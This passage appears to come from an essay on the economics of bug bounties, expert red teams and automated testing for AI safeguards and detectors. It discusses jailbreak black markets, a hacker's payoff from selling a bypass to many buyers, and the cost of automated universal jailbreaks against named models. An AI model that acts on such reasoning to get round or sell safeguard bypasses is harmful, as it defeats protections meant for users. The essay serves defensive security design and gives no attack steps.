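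Google provides the best evidence on what more money does. In July 2024 it raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 in its main bounty. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the number of vulnerabilities reported before and after:

| Type of vulnerability | Change in average payment | Monthly number before | Monthly number after |
|---|---|---|---|
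| Reports of exceptional quality | +157% | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| High or critical severity | +230% | 9.9 | 15.3 |

Two Google bounties that kept their old rewards showed no significant increase. Wang and colleagues cannot rule out other causes, but they chose a period before AI tools became common in bug hunting. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but the higher rewards attracted a few unusually productive ones and led existing participants to look for more valuable flaws. That is encouraging if success against a detector depends on rare skill, because its owner then needs a few people with that skill more than a larger crowd.

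Other data suggest a weaker response. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a study of more than 3,800 programme-months on HackerOne in which the number of reports barely responded to the size of the bounty. Wang and colleagues' distinction between professionals and people who find a bug by chance may explain the difference, because the second group is larger and would report the bug for any reasonable sum.

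A bigger crowd lowers the reward each member can expect. If a $35,000 prize goes to the first person to find a certain bypass, and anyone who spends 50 hours on it has a 10% chance of finding it, a lone searcher can expect $3,500, or $70 an hour. With 20 searchers, the chance that somebody succeeds rises to 88%, but each can expect only about $1,540, or $31 an hour. The owner gains as long as people keep joining, but those with the best-paid alternatives will probably leave first. Paying for each distinct technique, as Anthropic does, reduces this effect because a second finder with a different method still earns something.

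Entry rules also reduce the number of researchers who take part. Oyama and colleagues extend Gal-Or's model to include the costs of reading reports and of rules against junk reports, such as deposits and compulsory demonstrations. These rules burden only researchers, since criminals never submit reports. In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to nine. Each of the nine searches harder, but total effort falls and criminals find flaws first more often. If reports cost nothing to read, the vendor's expected losses rise by 9%. If reading them is expensive enough, the savings outweigh the extra damage. The rules do the most harm to vendors that would lose most from an attack. Vetting and confidentiality agreements place a similar burden on researchers, although the model leaves out their safety benefits.

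Interest also fades with time. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 programmes on HackerOne and how new programmes affect those already running. According to a later account of their results, new programmes draw researchers away from older ones, and the chance of a find falls in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where *t* is the programme's age. At that rate, a programme would receive 37% as many finds in its twelfth month as in its first. If a standing bounty receives no reports in its second year, the reason may be that researchers have moved to other programmes.

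### Keeping or selling a bypass

A hacker who has found a bypass can report it, use it, sell it or save it. Reporting is worth the bounty multiplied by the chance of getting paid, plus any reputation. If the top reward is $35,000 and the hacker thinks there is an even chance that the owner will reject the report or call it a duplicate, the expected payment is $17,500. Selling is worth the market price minus the expected loss from getting caught. Oyama and colleagues cite research in which underground prices for software exploits were comparable to or higher than legitimate bounties.

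Two things make selling an evasion more attractive. A bypass that consists of text can be sold to many buyers, whereas a bounty pays once. And if a programme pays only once per technique, the finder is left with variations that are worthless to the programme but still useful to a criminal. However, each additional buyer makes the owner more likely to notice the bypass and retrain the detector, which limits what a careful buyer would pay.

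*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes that developers buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what an amateur attacker, defined as someone with less than $30,000, could afford. The market price then becomes a rough measure of security, since amateurs can't afford a jailbreak that sells for more than that. But regular purchases would also encourage people to produce more jailbreaks for sale, so a developer would do better to pay enough through its own bounty.

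### Planting a known flaw

A hacker considering a well-defended target may reasonably fear that there is nothing to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes that the owner plant a flaw, announce that one exists and offer a prize for finding it. In the paper's model, each person has a private cost of searching and takes part only if the expected prizes exceed it. The planted flaw raises the expected prize, so more people search, and some of them find real flaws while looking for it.

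In the paper's numerical example, two people each decide whether to search for a real flaw that has a 50% chance of existing. If it exists, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it. When the whole prize budget is on the real flaw, each person has a 12% chance of searching. If the owner moves part of the budget to a planted flaw that every searcher finds, that chance rises to 22%. The chance that somebody finds the real flaw, if it exists, then rises from about 12% to 21%, and the owner's net benefit rises by about a quarter. An owner with a large enough budget would gain nothing from planting a flaw, because the ordinary prize would already attract as many searchers as the owner wants.

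One planted flaw is enough, since its only purpose is to attract people and the easiest flaw does that most cheaply. The owner must be able to prove that it planted one, which it can do by publishing a cryptographic commitment before the contest. The commitment hides the details but lets everyone check them afterward.

Gersbach and colleagues add that planted flaws could show how many people are searching and how thoroughly. For a detector, this information could be more valuable than the extra effort. Suppose the owner of a malware detector gives contestants a copy with ten planted blind spots and they find eight. The owner then has some evidence that they would also have found most natural weaknesses of similar difficulty. If they find none of the planted ones, their failure to find natural ones is very weak evidence that the detector has few.

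*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three AI models 18 attempts each to find six known software bugs. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. All three also reported other suspected flaws, so the number of reports was a poor measure of their ability to find the known bugs. Anyone relying on Kimi K2 alone would have had no reason to be reassured when it failed to find these bugs.

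Gersbach and colleagues recommend planting a single easy flaw, which is best for attracting searchers, but measurement would need several flaws of graded difficulty. The owner also can't plant weaknesses it hasn't thought of, and retraining a detector to ignore one kind of attack may weaken it against others. A simpler option is to give testers both the current version and an earlier one with known bypasses, without saying which is which. Gray Swan's blind bounty on Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar built-in check, because the same testers succeeded far more often against the weakest model.

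### Bounties, expert teams and automated testing

A bounty buys time cheaply. Anthropic's first one paid about $20 in rewards for each estimated hour of testing, and its public challenge paid about $15. These figures leave out staff time and free access to the model. But the owner can't decide which hours it gets, and may not know how many people tried. The three approaches differ in these respects:

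| | Bounty or contest | Paid expert team | Continuous automated testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main costs | Rewards for success, and triage | Wages, whatever the result | Computing, set-up and checking the grader |
| Coverage | Many people and ideas, spread unevenly | Tasks the owner chooses, few people | Known techniques, on every version |
| What a success shows | Someone could do it under the rules | Roughly how long skilled people needed | How often a given attack works |
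| What a failure shows | Little, unless the owner logged effort | These people failed in a known time | A limit for the attacks in the test |

Automated testing is by far the cheapest method where defences are weak. Timm and colleagues' random search cost an average of $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Automated testing also gives the clearest statistics, because the tester knows exactly how many attempts the search made.

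Expert teams can take on long tasks that a bounty hunter would abandon as unlikely to pay, but their weakness is motivation. Anderson observes that evaluators paid by a vendor are often far worse at finding flaws than the competitors and students who attack a product after release. Clymer and colleagues worry that salaried testers may get bored, or may hold back if they own shares in the developer. They propose paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for successful attacks, replacing those who do much worse than the rest, and excluding anyone who stands to gain from the product's release. Bounty hunters don't need these measures because they earn nothing unless they succeed.

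Clymer and colleagues also show how to combine the evidence. The developer tracks how many harmful requests each tester gets answered as they spend more hours trying, and adds the time a real attacker would lose to account bans, which a separate team measures. The developer then estimates how many amateurs would give up given that much extra work, and from this how much the safeguards reduce expected harm. A single bypass need not overturn that estimate. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also assumes that the testers are better than the attackers on average, which is hard to establish in a bounty with anonymous entrants.

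An owner with a limited budget could run automated tests after every update, hire experts when the design changes, and keep a bounty open throughout. The bounty is the least predictable of the three, but it can reach capable people the owner would not have thought to hire.
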